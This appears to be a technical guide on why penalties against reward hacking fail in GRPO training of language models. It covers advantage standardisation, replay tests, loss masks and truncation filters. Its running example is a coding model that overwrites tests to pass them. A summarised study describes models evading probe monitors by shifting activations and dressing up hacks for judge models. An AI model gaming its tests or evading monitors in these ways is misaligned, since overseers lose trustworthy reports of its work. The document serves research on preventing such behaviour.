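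If the probability falls only for the penalised texts, the penalty has changed the weights, but its effect has not carried over to other problems. The trainer wanted the probability of the held-out episodes to fall too. The policy may have dropped a few wordings and kept the behaviour, so the next step is to measure the behaviour's rate in fresh samples, and then to check whether training on other episodes is raising its probability again.

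Penalised and good texts can fall together because they share wording, or because of general drift. Ren and Sutherland found an extreme case in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. None of the responses they tracked, including the preferred ones, became more likely during DPO. The lost probability had gone to the outputs that were already most likely under the model. Ren confirmed this by building a text from the model's most likely token at every position. The probability of this text rose while that of the other texts fell. The effect is strongest when training pushes down texts that the model is very unlikely to generate, so it should be weaker in GRPO, which penalises the policy's own samples. Scoring a text built from the most likely tokens takes little compute and can show whether the effect is present.

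If the probability of the penalised behaviour falls and then rises again, the first update worked and later ones undid it. The KL anchor may have pulled the policy back, or rewarded episodes with similar text may have made the behaviour more likely again. The advantage may also have changed sign as the mix of responses in each group changed, or the behaviour may have become so rare that no batch contained it. The update to replay is the one where the log shows the probability starting to rise.

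### The replay test

A replay test repeats one update with a single component changed. The trainer restores the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch, including the sampler's log-probabilities and the order of the mini-batches. The first replay changes nothing and should reproduce the changes recorded in the log. Each later replay removes or alters one component, such as the division by the standard deviation, the mask, the clipping limit or $\beta$, and the trainer then scores the same texts. A replay requires no new sampling, so it takes less compute than an ordinary training step.

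If two replays with nothing changed between them give different results, differences between components that are smaller than that gap can't be distinguished from noise. Nazemi and colleagues made their training software give identical results from run to run, and made its log-probabilities match the sampler's exactly. This slowed training, so they used it only for the comparisons that needed it, which seems sensible for replays too.

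Restoring the optimiser's state matters because, with an empty history, Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. The replay would then test a step that never took place. With the history restored, some of the movement comes from earlier batches. A replay with every advantage and $\beta$ set to zero measures that part. At Adam's usual settings, the current gradient makes up a tenth of the running average that sets the direction, so one step shows roughly a tenth of a component's eventual effect.

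*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* reports a test of this kind. For each mathematics question, the experiment reset the model to the same weights, took one GRPO step on eight responses and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct ones. It then repeated the step with all negative advantages set to zero, which removed the penalties on wrong answers. For two of the three small models, the correct responses gained much more without the penalties. For the third, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, many gained more but some gained less, so the penalties had helped those.

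One faulty component can also hide another, because the gradient multiplies their factors. Suppose that in a group of 16, eight responses fail and earn 0, four solve the problem honestly and earn 3, and four overwrite the tests and earn $3-c$. Suppose also that $c=1$, which gives the overwriting responses an advantage of about +0.58, and that a faulty mask leaves out the overwriting span. Raising $c$ to 3 changes the advantage to about −0.58, but the update still doesn't act directly on the span. Repairing only the mask makes overwriting more likely, because the advantage is still positive. A trainer who tried each repair alone would reject both, although making both would reduce the probability of overwriting.

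Gao and Gao found a similar interaction in full training runs. They tested a rounding rule that is correct on average and, separately, had the trainer compute its loss on the sampler's rounded weights. One version of the rounding rule, used alone, reduced accuracy to zero in all four long runs. Computing the loss on the rounded weights made no difference by itself. With both changes, the model learned faster than with the standard method on most tasks. When no single change helps in a replay, it is therefore worth testing pairs, since four components give only six pairs.

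### From one update to a whole run

A replay describes one update from one set of weights. Over a run, the policy writes different responses, group averages shift and small effects accumulate, so a component that helps at one stage can hurt at another. Removing negative advantages looked beneficial for many questions in the one-step test above, but over a full run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%.

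Early results can be a poor guide to later ones even when the settings stay the same. On a set of zebra puzzles (logic problems about who lives in which house), Gao and Gao's standard runs learned normally for about twenty steps and reached an accuracy of 0.57. Accuracy then collapsed in every run, to an average of 0.33, as the responses grew until they reached the length limit.

Evidence from DPO is mixed on whether early trends persist through training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the probability of preferred responses over four passes through the data. Of the responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the other three, compared with 4.21% under a modified loss. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the two halves of the DPO loss separately at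 successive checkpoints. The half that pushes down rejected responses initially worked against the model's eventual direction of change, but on unfamiliar data it later contributed to that change. Because DPO keeps training on the same texts, early trends probably last longer there than in GRPO. Replaying updates from the beginning, middle and end of a run is a reasonable precaution.

### Why the training loss is no substitute

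GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. At the first step on a batch every ratio is 1, so the reward part of the original GRPO loss is

$$-\frac1G\sum_i A_i=0,$$

whether the model overwrites the tests in one response or in fifteen. The gradient is not zero, but the loss on the trainer's dashboard contains no information about the behaviour. At later steps it reflects how far the ratios have moved on that batch, and the next batch contains different responses.

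The KL divergence between the old and new policies is not much better because, as *LoGRA* (2026) derives, KL has zero slope where the two policies agree, while the probabilities of individual tokens change in proportion to the step. In the earlier two-action example, the bad action's log-probability fell by 0.13, but the KL was only 0.002. Halving the step would halve the change in log-probability and quarter the KL.

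Both signals failed in the mismatch experiments on Qwen3-1.7B. In one GRPO run, the average training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while the KL estimates stayed nearly flat. In another, the reward dropped to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss.

### Tracking the likeliest tokens

Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, follow probabilities through whole RL runs with a method they call top-N probability dynamics. At every position in a sampled response, they rank the possible next tokens and record the log-probability of the one in rank $n$. They then average over positions and responses:

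$$\Lambda^{(n)}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta\big(v^{(n)}_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}\big).$$

Here $v^{(n)}_{i,t}$ is the token at rank $n$. The paper uses this measure instead of entropy because two distributions can have the same entropy but very different leading candidates, and instead of single-update studies because those miss the cumulative change. A few ranks are enough in practice, since the third candidate had a probability below 0.05 in more than 95% of cases.

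They trained Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO, with only the correct responses, and with only the wrong ones. Under GRPO, the policy increasingly sampled its top-ranked token. Training on only correct responses strengthened this trend, and training on only wrong ones slowed it but didn't stop it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO brought the average log-probability of the top-ranked token close to 0, while the second-ranked token's fell below −8 and the third's below −10. An average of −8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.0003. With drift this large, a saved text that contains a few second-ranked tokens can lose many nats of log-probability even when no penalty is applied.

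These averages alone cannot show what happened to overwriting, because the positions come from new samples and the second most likely token may change after each update. The trainer can adapt the method to the scoring set by logging the five most likely tokens at the first position of each saved span before the update, then scoring the same five afterwards. If the token that begins the overwriting loses probability, the changes in the other four show where much of it went, perhaps to an honest solution or to another command that edits the test file.

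*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) re-scores entire saved agent episodes under the models from before and after RL, holding the history fixed, and keeps a running total of the log-ratio across actions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the trained model's individual actions remained plausible under the original model. If a coding agent overwrites tests late in a long episode, a running total like this shows at which action the two policies begin to differ.

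## The size and sign of the penalty after reward standardisation

The advantage is a natural first thing to check when an update has left overwriting as likely as before. GRPO standardises rewards that already include the penalty, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The division can make the size of the penalty irrelevant, and the subtraction can leave a penalised episode with a positive advantage, so that the update makes overwriting more likely.

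### A fixed penalty within one group

Suppose all $G$ responses to a problem would have earned the same reward, $r$, and the trainer subtracts $c$ from the $k$ responses that overwrite the tests. The group's mean is then $r-kc/G$. Each penalised episode lies $c(G-k)/G$ below the mean, and each of the others lies $ck/G$ above it. The standard deviation comes to $c\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. After the division, the advantages are

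$$A_{\text{penalised}}=-\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{other}}=+\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

The penalty has cancelled. A trainer who raises $c$ from 0.01 to 100 gets the same update, and all that matters is how many of the responses overwrote the tests. For groups of 16:

| Overwriting episodes | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other episode | Overwriting, without the division, $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
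| 1 | −3.87 | +0.26 | −0.94 |
| 4 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.75 |
| 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| 15 | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | none left | 0 |

Training software may give slightly different figures. If it computes the standard deviation with $n-1$ instead of $n$, a single penalised episode in 16 gets an advantage of −3.75, by the formula that *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives for groups with a few zero-reward samples. The software also adds a small constant to the deviation to avoid dividing by zero, $10^{-6}$ according to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026). Even with a penalty of only 0.001, this constant reduces the advantage by just 0.4% or so when one episode in 16 is penalised. When all 16 episodes overwrite the tests, every reward equals the mean, so a penalty of any size has no effect.

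With 15 overwriting episodes, each has an advantage of only −0.26, while the one honest response has +3.87. Most of the pressure on any single text then comes from rewarding that response. For the group as a whole, let $q=k/G$, and let $\bar g$ stand for the average gradient of the log-probability over episodes of one kind. Leaving aside any division by response length, the update is

$$-\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\big(\bar g_{\text{overwriting}}-\bar g_{\text{other}}\big).$$

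*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same form for pass/fail rewards and describes the size of the update as the group's disagreement. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but omits the division, has $c\,q(1-q)$ in place of the square root. When overwriting falls from half of a group to one response in 16, the factor shrinks by about half with the division and by more than three quarters without it. The division therefore makes the penalty weaken more slowly as the behaviour becomes less common, as long as the group still contains it.

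### A penalty standardised over the whole batch

Some trainers compute the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, so all problems share one scale. A penalty of $c$ then lowers an episode's advantage by about $c/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the batch's standard deviation. A penalty of 1 lowers the advantage by about 2 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, but by only about 0.67 when $\sigma$ is 1.5.

The coding model could go from one figure to the other just by learning. If it solves 3% of the problems, at a reward of 3 each, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5. When it solves half of them, the standard deviation is 1.5, so the standardised penalty $c/\sigma$ has fallen by about two thirds with $c$ unchanged. A plot of $c/\sigma$ over the run shows this decline.

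Raising $c$ helps here only up to a point, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the other rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the trainer penalises 5% of the episodes, independently of their other rewards. After standardisation, a penalty of 1 becomes 0.66 units, a penalty of 3 becomes 1.83 and a penalty of 10 becomes 3.78. The standardised penalty can't exceed 4.59, however large $c$ is. Raising $c$ from 1 to 10 also shrinks the difference between solving a problem and failing it from 1.98 units to 1.13.

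It helps to check which episodes or steps the software pools, because the size of the pool limits the advantages. In a pool of $n$ rewards, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ in size, or $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ if the software computes the standard deviation by dividing by $n-1$. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agent training with four episodes per group, in which the software pooled every step of every episode, up to 200 steps in all. The second limit is 1.5 for a pool of four and about 14 for a pool of 200. The advantages in those runs reached 5 to 9, so the pool could not have been just the four episodes. For groups of 16, any advantage larger than 3.9 in size indicates a larger pool or a further rescaling step.

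### When the update reinforces penalised episodes

The rewards in a group usually differ even before the penalty is applied. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem. Four of its 16 responses overwrite the tests and receive $3-1=2$ after the penalty, while the other twelve are honest attempts that fail and receive 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the overwriting responses have an advantage of +1.73 and the honest ones −0.58. The detector has worked, and the reward log shows the deduction on all four overwriting responses, but the update reinforces overwriting and discourages honest attempts.

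With no penalty, the advantage would also have been +1.73. In this group, every $c$ below 3 gives +1.73, a $c$ of exactly 3 gives 0, and every larger $c$ gives −1.73.

The sign depends only on subtracting the mean, since dividing by a positive number cannot change it. An overwriting episode has a negative advantage when it earns less than the average of the group's other episodes. If the model honestly solves a share $s$ of those others, the condition is

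$$c>3(1-s).$$

If nine in ten honest attempts at a problem succeed, the penalty $c$ must exceed 0.3 to discourage overwriting. If none succeed, it must exceed 3. Training with a single value of $c$ can therefore discourage overwriting on easy problems and encourage it on hard ones, where the model has most to gain from it.

The next table shows the group from the replay example (eight honest failures, four honest solutions and four overwriting responses) under a range of penalties.

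| Penalty | Overwriting | Honest solution | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +0.58 | +1.35 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 0.00 | +1.63 | −0.82 |
| 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.67 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −1.63 | +1.09 | +0.27 |

With a penalty between 2 and 3, the update pushes overwriting down, but it pushes honest failures down harder because overwriting still earns more. Overwriting is the worst outcome on every problem only when the penalty exceeds 3, the full reward for passing the tests. With a very large penalty, such as 10, the update makes honest failures more likely, and the gap in standardised reward between solving the problem and honestly failing it is about a third of what it is at 3.

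Checking the sign should come before every other test, because repairing a faulty mask while the sign is wrong makes overwriting more likely. The trainer logs the advantage that enters the loss for each penalised episode, after all rescaling, and counts how many of these advantages are negative, zero and positive. This requires no re-scoring or replay. The counts need to be separate for each problem, because a negative average can hide positive values on the hardest ones.

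### Scaling all rewards is different from raising the penalty

Multiplying all the rewards by 10 does not strengthen a weak penalty under GRPO, because the mean and the standard deviation also grow tenfold. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that, because of the optimiser, it can also have no effect in variants that skip dividing by the standard deviation.

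AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of the gradient's square. Its step is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

If every reward is ten times as large, so is the gradient. Then $m$ grows by a factor of 10, $v$ by 100 and $\sqrt v$ by 10, so the step stays the same.

The proof requires that there be no KL term, because larger rewards would outweigh it, and that the constant $\epsilon$ be negligible. PyTorch's default of $10^{-8}$ normally is, but Fontana and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which can be comparable to small gradients. The result also assumes that the run has used the larger rewards from the start. In a replay of one update, the restored averages still reflect the old rewards, so scaling up the new ones does change the step. This effect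 would mostly fade once the averages adjust to the new rewards.

Raising $c$ alone usually changes the direction of the gradient, which AdamW cannot undo. Fontana and colleagues illustrate the difference between scaling every reward and changing only one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying them by 100 gives 0, 50 and 100, which keeps the same preferences, whereas 0, 49 and 100 does not. Suppose the coding model's rewards are 3 for a solution, 2 for overwriting and 0 for an honest failure. Doubling them gives 6, 4 and 0, so overwriting still scores higher than failure. Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 instead gives 3, −1 and 0, so overwriting scores lower than failure. The exception is a group in which only the penalty varies, because a larger $c$ then multiplies every reward difference by the same factor and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the change.

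### Standardising the penalty on its own

When the trainer adds several rewards together before standardising, different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantages. In a group of two responses, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward separately within the group, adds the results with chosen weights, and then rescales over the batch. If one response earns both of two rewards and the other earns neither, the advantages before the batch rescaling are −1.41 and +1.41.

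A penalty can be one of these separate rewards. In the group with four overwriting episodes and twelve honest failures, passing the tests contributes +1.73 to each overwriting episode and the penalty contributes −1.73. At equal weights they cancel, so this group neither reinforces nor discourages overwriting. If overwriting always passes the tests, a penalty weight above the weight for passing makes the sum for overwriting episodes negative in every group that also contains another kind of response. Passes are then at least as common as overwriting, and more common outcomes have smaller standardised values, so before weighting, passing adds no more than the penalty subtracts. The size of $c$ no longer matters, and the trainer controls the penalty through its weight.

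Liu and colleagues tested separate standardisation on tool calling, with a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with this method and five times with ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO reached an average accuracy of 30.2% and correct format in 76.3% of responses. With separate standardisation, these figures were 32.8% and 80.7%.

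Their experiments suggest that changing a reward's weight is not a precise way to adjust a behaviour. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for correct mathematics and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 made a clear difference on the hardest benchmark. Meeting the length limit was much easier than solving the problems, so the model learned it at almost any weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The equivalent for the coding model would be to reward passing the tests only if the model left them intact, which amounts to a penalty of exactly 3.

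To see how much of an update comes from the penalty, the trainer can adapt a measurement from Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*. They split the loss into one part per reward and compute the gradient of each part with respect to the tokens' log-probabilities, without propagating it back through the network. The rest of the calculation, from log-probabilities to weights, is the same for both parts, so the ratio of the two gradients' lengths is a fair approximation of the rewards' relative effects on the weights. It is only approximate because the network can amplify some gradient directions more than others.

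Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B without answer keys, using one reward for agreement among its answers and one for its confidence. When they added the rewards before standardising, the confidence part was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement part throughout training. When they standardised each reward separately, the two parts were similar in size. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 69.4% with the first method and had dropped to 46.5% by step 280. With separate standardisation, it peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280.

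Separating a penalty's contribution to the gradient from the reward's needs no extra pass through the model, because each gradient entry is the token's logged coefficient computed with one part of the advantage. In the group that the model could not solve, an overwriting episode's advantage of +1.73 consists of +2.60 from passing the tests and −0.87 from the penalty. The penalty does enter the update, but the reward is three times as large. The trainer should log both signed parts as well as the gradient's length, because the length has no sign.

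### Whether to divide by the deviation

The best evidence against dividing by the standard deviation comes from tasks with graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The division gives both groups similar advantages, even though the responses in the second group hardly differ in quality. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the division led to faster learning and higher peak rewards. The paper describes the division as often reasonable for pass/fail rewards.

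Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, found a subtler distortion in a model that forecasts events. They rewarded it with scoring rules under which honest probabilities earn the most on average. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation breaks this property, because rewards can vary more for one outcome than for another, and the division gives the more variable outcome less weight. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 70%. Under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, the rewards vary about 2.3 times as much when the event does not happen. By their formula, the update then pushes the forecast towards roughly 84%. In training runs with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, the division made the probabilities progressively worse and too extreme but left accuracy largely unchanged, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have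 revealed the problem.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change where training settles when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) computed a shift of up to 0.19 in the final mix of answers under a diversity bonus, and trained policies came within 0.01 of the predicted values. With groups of two, the standardised rewards depend only on the sign of the difference between the two rewards, not its size.

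Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The rate of correctly formatted responses fell from 76.3% to 0%, while accuracy stayed about the same. They attribute this to unstable training. Another likely factor is that the format reward was small relative to the reward for correct calls. When responses differ only in format, the training signal stays weak unless the division scales that difference up to unit variance. A small penalty could have little effect for the same reason.

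On mathematics, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the data. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly identical, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation made the updates too large, so training went better without the division. On hard problems, the division made little difference. The most reliable method subtracted the group's mean and divided by the batch's standard deviation.

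That combination also suits a fixed penalty. It compares each response with others to the same problem. All groups share one scale, so a penalty of 2 counts twice as much as a penalty of 1 if the deviation is the same. However, it loses the extra weight that group-wise division puts on uncommon behaviour. None of these experiments measured a penalised behaviour directly, so a trainer who is unsure should compare the options by replaying some updates.

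### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested many kinds of penalty in full training runs. They trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with standardised advantages and a small KL term. Each update used 16 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, and they repeated every setting with ten random seeds.

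They built three environments, each with a flaw that the model could exploit:

- In the coding environment, a response earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could pass by defining its own version of the test function.
- In the medical environment, it earned 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer, but also 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess.
- In the biography environment, the reward counted detail twice as heavily as accuracy, so inventing facts paid off.

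The penalties came from two kinds of imperfect monitor: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge, which is a larger language model that reads the response. Wong and colleagues counted a coding run as hacking if exploits came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the model's answers degenerated until fewer than about 6% were correct.

Without a monitor, every run on the standard coding problems ended in hacking. With a penalty of 3, equal to the reward for passing, most runs still did. Wong and colleagues then varied the penalty's weight (1.5, 3 or 6), the monitor's threshold, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or grew with the monitor's score. They summarised each setting by the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward, measured over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. Fewer runs ended in hacking when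 this ratio was larger (correlation −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties failed completely. In these runs, the model learned to hack despite the penalties and did not need to evade the monitor.

This is unsurprising given the rewards. At its standard threshold, the coding probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other responses in a test before training. The averages below assume those rates, code that always compiles, and an honest success rate of 20%, the model's starting rate.

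| Penalty | Reward for a caught hack | Average for a hack | Average for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | −2.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

An honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. At the lightest penalty weight, even a hack that the probe catches earns more than that, so the update reinforces it on problems the model can't solve. At a weight of 3, a caught hack earns the same as an honest failure, but about half of all hacks go uncaught. On average, hacking stops earning more than an honest failure only near a weight of 6. With the strictest threshold, the probe caught just 13% of hacks, and no penalty in the experiment was large enough to offset the reward from the hacks it missed.

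When the penalty had its highest weight and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated. Typically, most responses in a group had negative rewards, and a few useless ones, such as a function that simply returned its input, were not penalised and so ranked above the other wrong answers. Standardisation probably made this worse, because when every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only through small differences in the monitor's score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges them. Degeneration was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in the study's 670 runs.

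Stronger penalties from probes also correlated weakly with more evasion (0.24 in absolute value). The model usually began with hacks that the probe already missed, and once hacking was common, it shifted its internal activations so that the probe gave hacks lower scores. Against judges, it learned to make hacks look legitimate. It followed 29% of hacks with an explanation of the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. At accuracies of 70% and 90%, monitors with simulated random errors, which have no pattern to exploit, did as well as or better than the real ones.

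Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations but did not reliably prevent hacking. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in hacking. The labels covered only successful hacks, meaning responses that passed their own version of the tests without a correct solution. Responses that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem stayed in the batch and received the same reward as honest solutions, because nothing penalised overwriting itself.

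On easier problems, which the model could initially solve 49% of the time, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and the hacking emerged about 70 steps later on average. This fits the condition for the sign, because when more solutions are honest, the group's average reward is higher and a hack has less of an advantage.

Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in the other two environments, using lower thresholds, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped responses. In the medical environment, the improved probe and judge reduced hacking by 22 and 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In the biography environment, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. That probe caught about 30% of the invented biographies that emerged during training,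 so most stayed in the batch and kept their reward.

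## Loss masks and truncation that leave penalised tokens out of the gradient

An episode with a negative reward in the log and a negative advantage in the batch still adds nothing to the gradient if its loss mask is zero. Training software often contains several masks for different purposes, and some filters discard whole episodes before the loss computation.

### Masks on parts of an episode

The loss should skip the prompt and the tools' replies, because the model did not write them. The boundary is easy to get wrong in agent episodes because a penalised command, such as one that overwrites a test file, is right next to the tool's reply. *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for part of Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, requires a chat template that leaves the formatting of earlier messages unchanged when a tool's reply is added. With other templates, token positions can shift,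 and the mask may then exclude part of the command from the loss. The simplest check is to decode the unmasked tokens of a few penalised episodes and read them.

A trainer may also mask the written reasoning, so that the penalty cannot train the model to hide its intentions there. But if the model decides in its reasoning to overwrite the tests, the command that follows may be nearly certain. The mask then removes the tokens where the model could still have chosen differently, and a penalty hardly changes the probability of tokens when it is already near 1.

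Hugging Face's *Paper Index* describes another mask, which trains only on the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain. On Qwen3 models this matched or beat training on every token. The mask should keep the point where the model chooses between an honest solution and overwriting, as long as the model is still uncertain which to choose. Once overwriting has become routine, the mask can exclude every token of the behaviour.

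Formatting tokens are another candidate for masking, since they often dominate the optimisation, according to earlier work that Fontana and colleagues cite. A mask on them could remove the marker that opens a tool call, which may be where the model commits itself to editing a file. (Methods that force a behaviour's first tokens may leave those out of the loss as well.)

### Responses that reach the length limit

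Trainers cap response length to save computation. A response that reaches the cap has no final answer and normally gets a low reward. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this punishes sound reasoning for being long. Its *overlong filtering* masks the loss of every truncated response to reduce reward noise.

The filter drops every response that reaches the length limit, whatever the reason for its low reward. Suppose the coding model overwrites the tests in 100 of 500 responses. In 40 of them, it replaces the test file and stops. In the other 60, it rewrites the tests one by one, explaining each change, until it reaches the limit. The detector catches all 100 and the reward log contains 100 penalties, but only the 40 responses that replaced the file contribute to the gradient.

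Suppose the 40 penalties reduce the short form from 8% of responses to 1%. If the lost probability spreads over all other responses in proportion to their existing probabilities, the long form grows from 12% to 12.9%. Overwriting falls from 20% to 13.9% and then stalls, and the filter now removes 93% of the penalties instead of 60%. When a penalised behaviour stops declining partway and the remaining cases are unusually long, this filter is a likely cause.

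If the software zeroes only the loss mask, the rewards of masked episodes still count towards the group's mean and so affect the other episodes' advantages. Suppose four penalised episodes in a group of 16 are masked and the other twelve earn equal rewards. The twelve keep their advantages of +0.58, but the four at −1.73 no longer offset them. Fontana and colleagues prove that when all responses in a group begin with the same text and have equal weights, their contributions to the gradient on that shared opening cancel. With the four masked, the remaining advantages sum to about +6.9, so the update makes the shared opening more likely, even if it often leads to overwriting.

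TRL leaves the filter off by default. Its default length limit is 256 tokens, so a trainer who turns on the filter without raising the limit could lose most of a batch. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* shows code that treats any response without an end-of-sequence token as truncated. The documentation advises against the filter because a batch with many truncated responses can lose all its tokens, which makes the KL term undefined.

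The filter can cancel a length penalty. *DAPO* describes a deduction that rises linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit of 20,480. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing the recipe turn on both this deduction and the filter. With both on, a response that ends at 18,432 tokens loses half a point and receives a gradient, but one that runs into the limit loses a full point and receives no gradient.

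Later recipes differ on whether to use the filter. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues found that the filter helped substantially with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and much less with 20,000. At the higher limit, it mostly removed repetitive text that never ended. Their recipe leaves the filter out and did better than DAPO on models without instruction tuning, though the two recipes differ in other ways. *DeepSearch* (2025) gives incomplete trajectories a score of −1 to discourage the model from stopping early.

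Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncWebRL*, trained web-browsing agents with limits of 10, 20 or 30 steps and counted every trajectory that ran out of steps as a failure. They accept that this loses some useful signal, but argue that if another attempt at the same task succeeded within the limit, some actions in the unfinished one must have been poor. Most of their failures came from running out of steps, so excluding those trajectories would have removed most of the negative examples, though they did not test this. Their argument is even stronger for a penalised behaviour such as overwriting the tests, which is wrong whether or not the episode finishes.

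Truncation can also remove the behaviour span without any mask. If the model would have overwritten the tests only after reaching the sampling limit, the behaviour never happens in training, although it may appear in use under a higher limit. The software may also sample long episodes but shorten them before computing the gradient. The penalty is then computed from the whole episode but applied only to its beginning, which may be honest work. To rule this out, the trainer compares the position where each span ends with both the sampling limit and the gradient limit.

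### Groups that a filter discards

*DAPO* discards every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Every answer in such a group has zero advantage, so these groups shrink the batch's gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. TRL does not support this *dynamic sampling*, but *UloRL* (2025) uses it, as do Bai and colleagues, who wait for 16 groups with both right and wrong answers before each training step.

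DAPO discards groups in which the responses are all correct or all incorrect. This removes no gradient if correctness is the only reward, but it can remove some when there is also a penalty, because the rule ignores other differences in reward. Suppose all 16 responses in a group pass the tests, four of them by overwriting the tests. After the penalty, those four have advantages of −1.73, but DAPO discards the group, including the four penalties, because every response passed. The filter should instead test whether the final rewards differ.

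CPPO, one of ten GRPO-style methods that Fontana and colleagues compare, drops responses whose advantages are close to zero. When 15 of 16 responses overwrite the tests, each of the 15 has an advantage of −0.26. A threshold of 0.3 on these standardised values would drop all 15 penalties and keep only the reward for the honest response.

### Episodes that have become off-policy

An episode is *off-policy* when the policy being trained gives it a different probability from the policy that sampled it, either after several steps on one batch or because the two engines disagree. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, masks a whole response when both of these conditions hold:

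$$A_i<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}>\delta.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampler's probability and $\delta$ is a threshold. The average is positive when the response has become less likely since sampling, so the rule removes the penalty once that drop is large enough. With $\delta=0.01$, a 500-token response loses its penalty gradient once its log-probability has fallen by 5 nats. Ratio clipping does something similar to single tokens. General drift or a difference between the sampling and training engines can also trigger the mask before the penalty has lowered the response's probability. The mask doesn't apply to the KL term, which can still pull a masked response back towards the reference model.

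DeepSeek justifies the rule by arguing that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while badly outdated negative examples can mislead or destabilise training. It reports that the mask improved stability in some cases but gives no figures.

In *CARM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that rises and falls can cancel in such an average. If one token becomes ten times as likely and another becomes a tenth as likely, the average shows no change. Their mask averages absolute values instead and applies to both positive and negative advantages. It would have kept only 161 of the 1,024 responses in one batch from Qwen3.5-4B.

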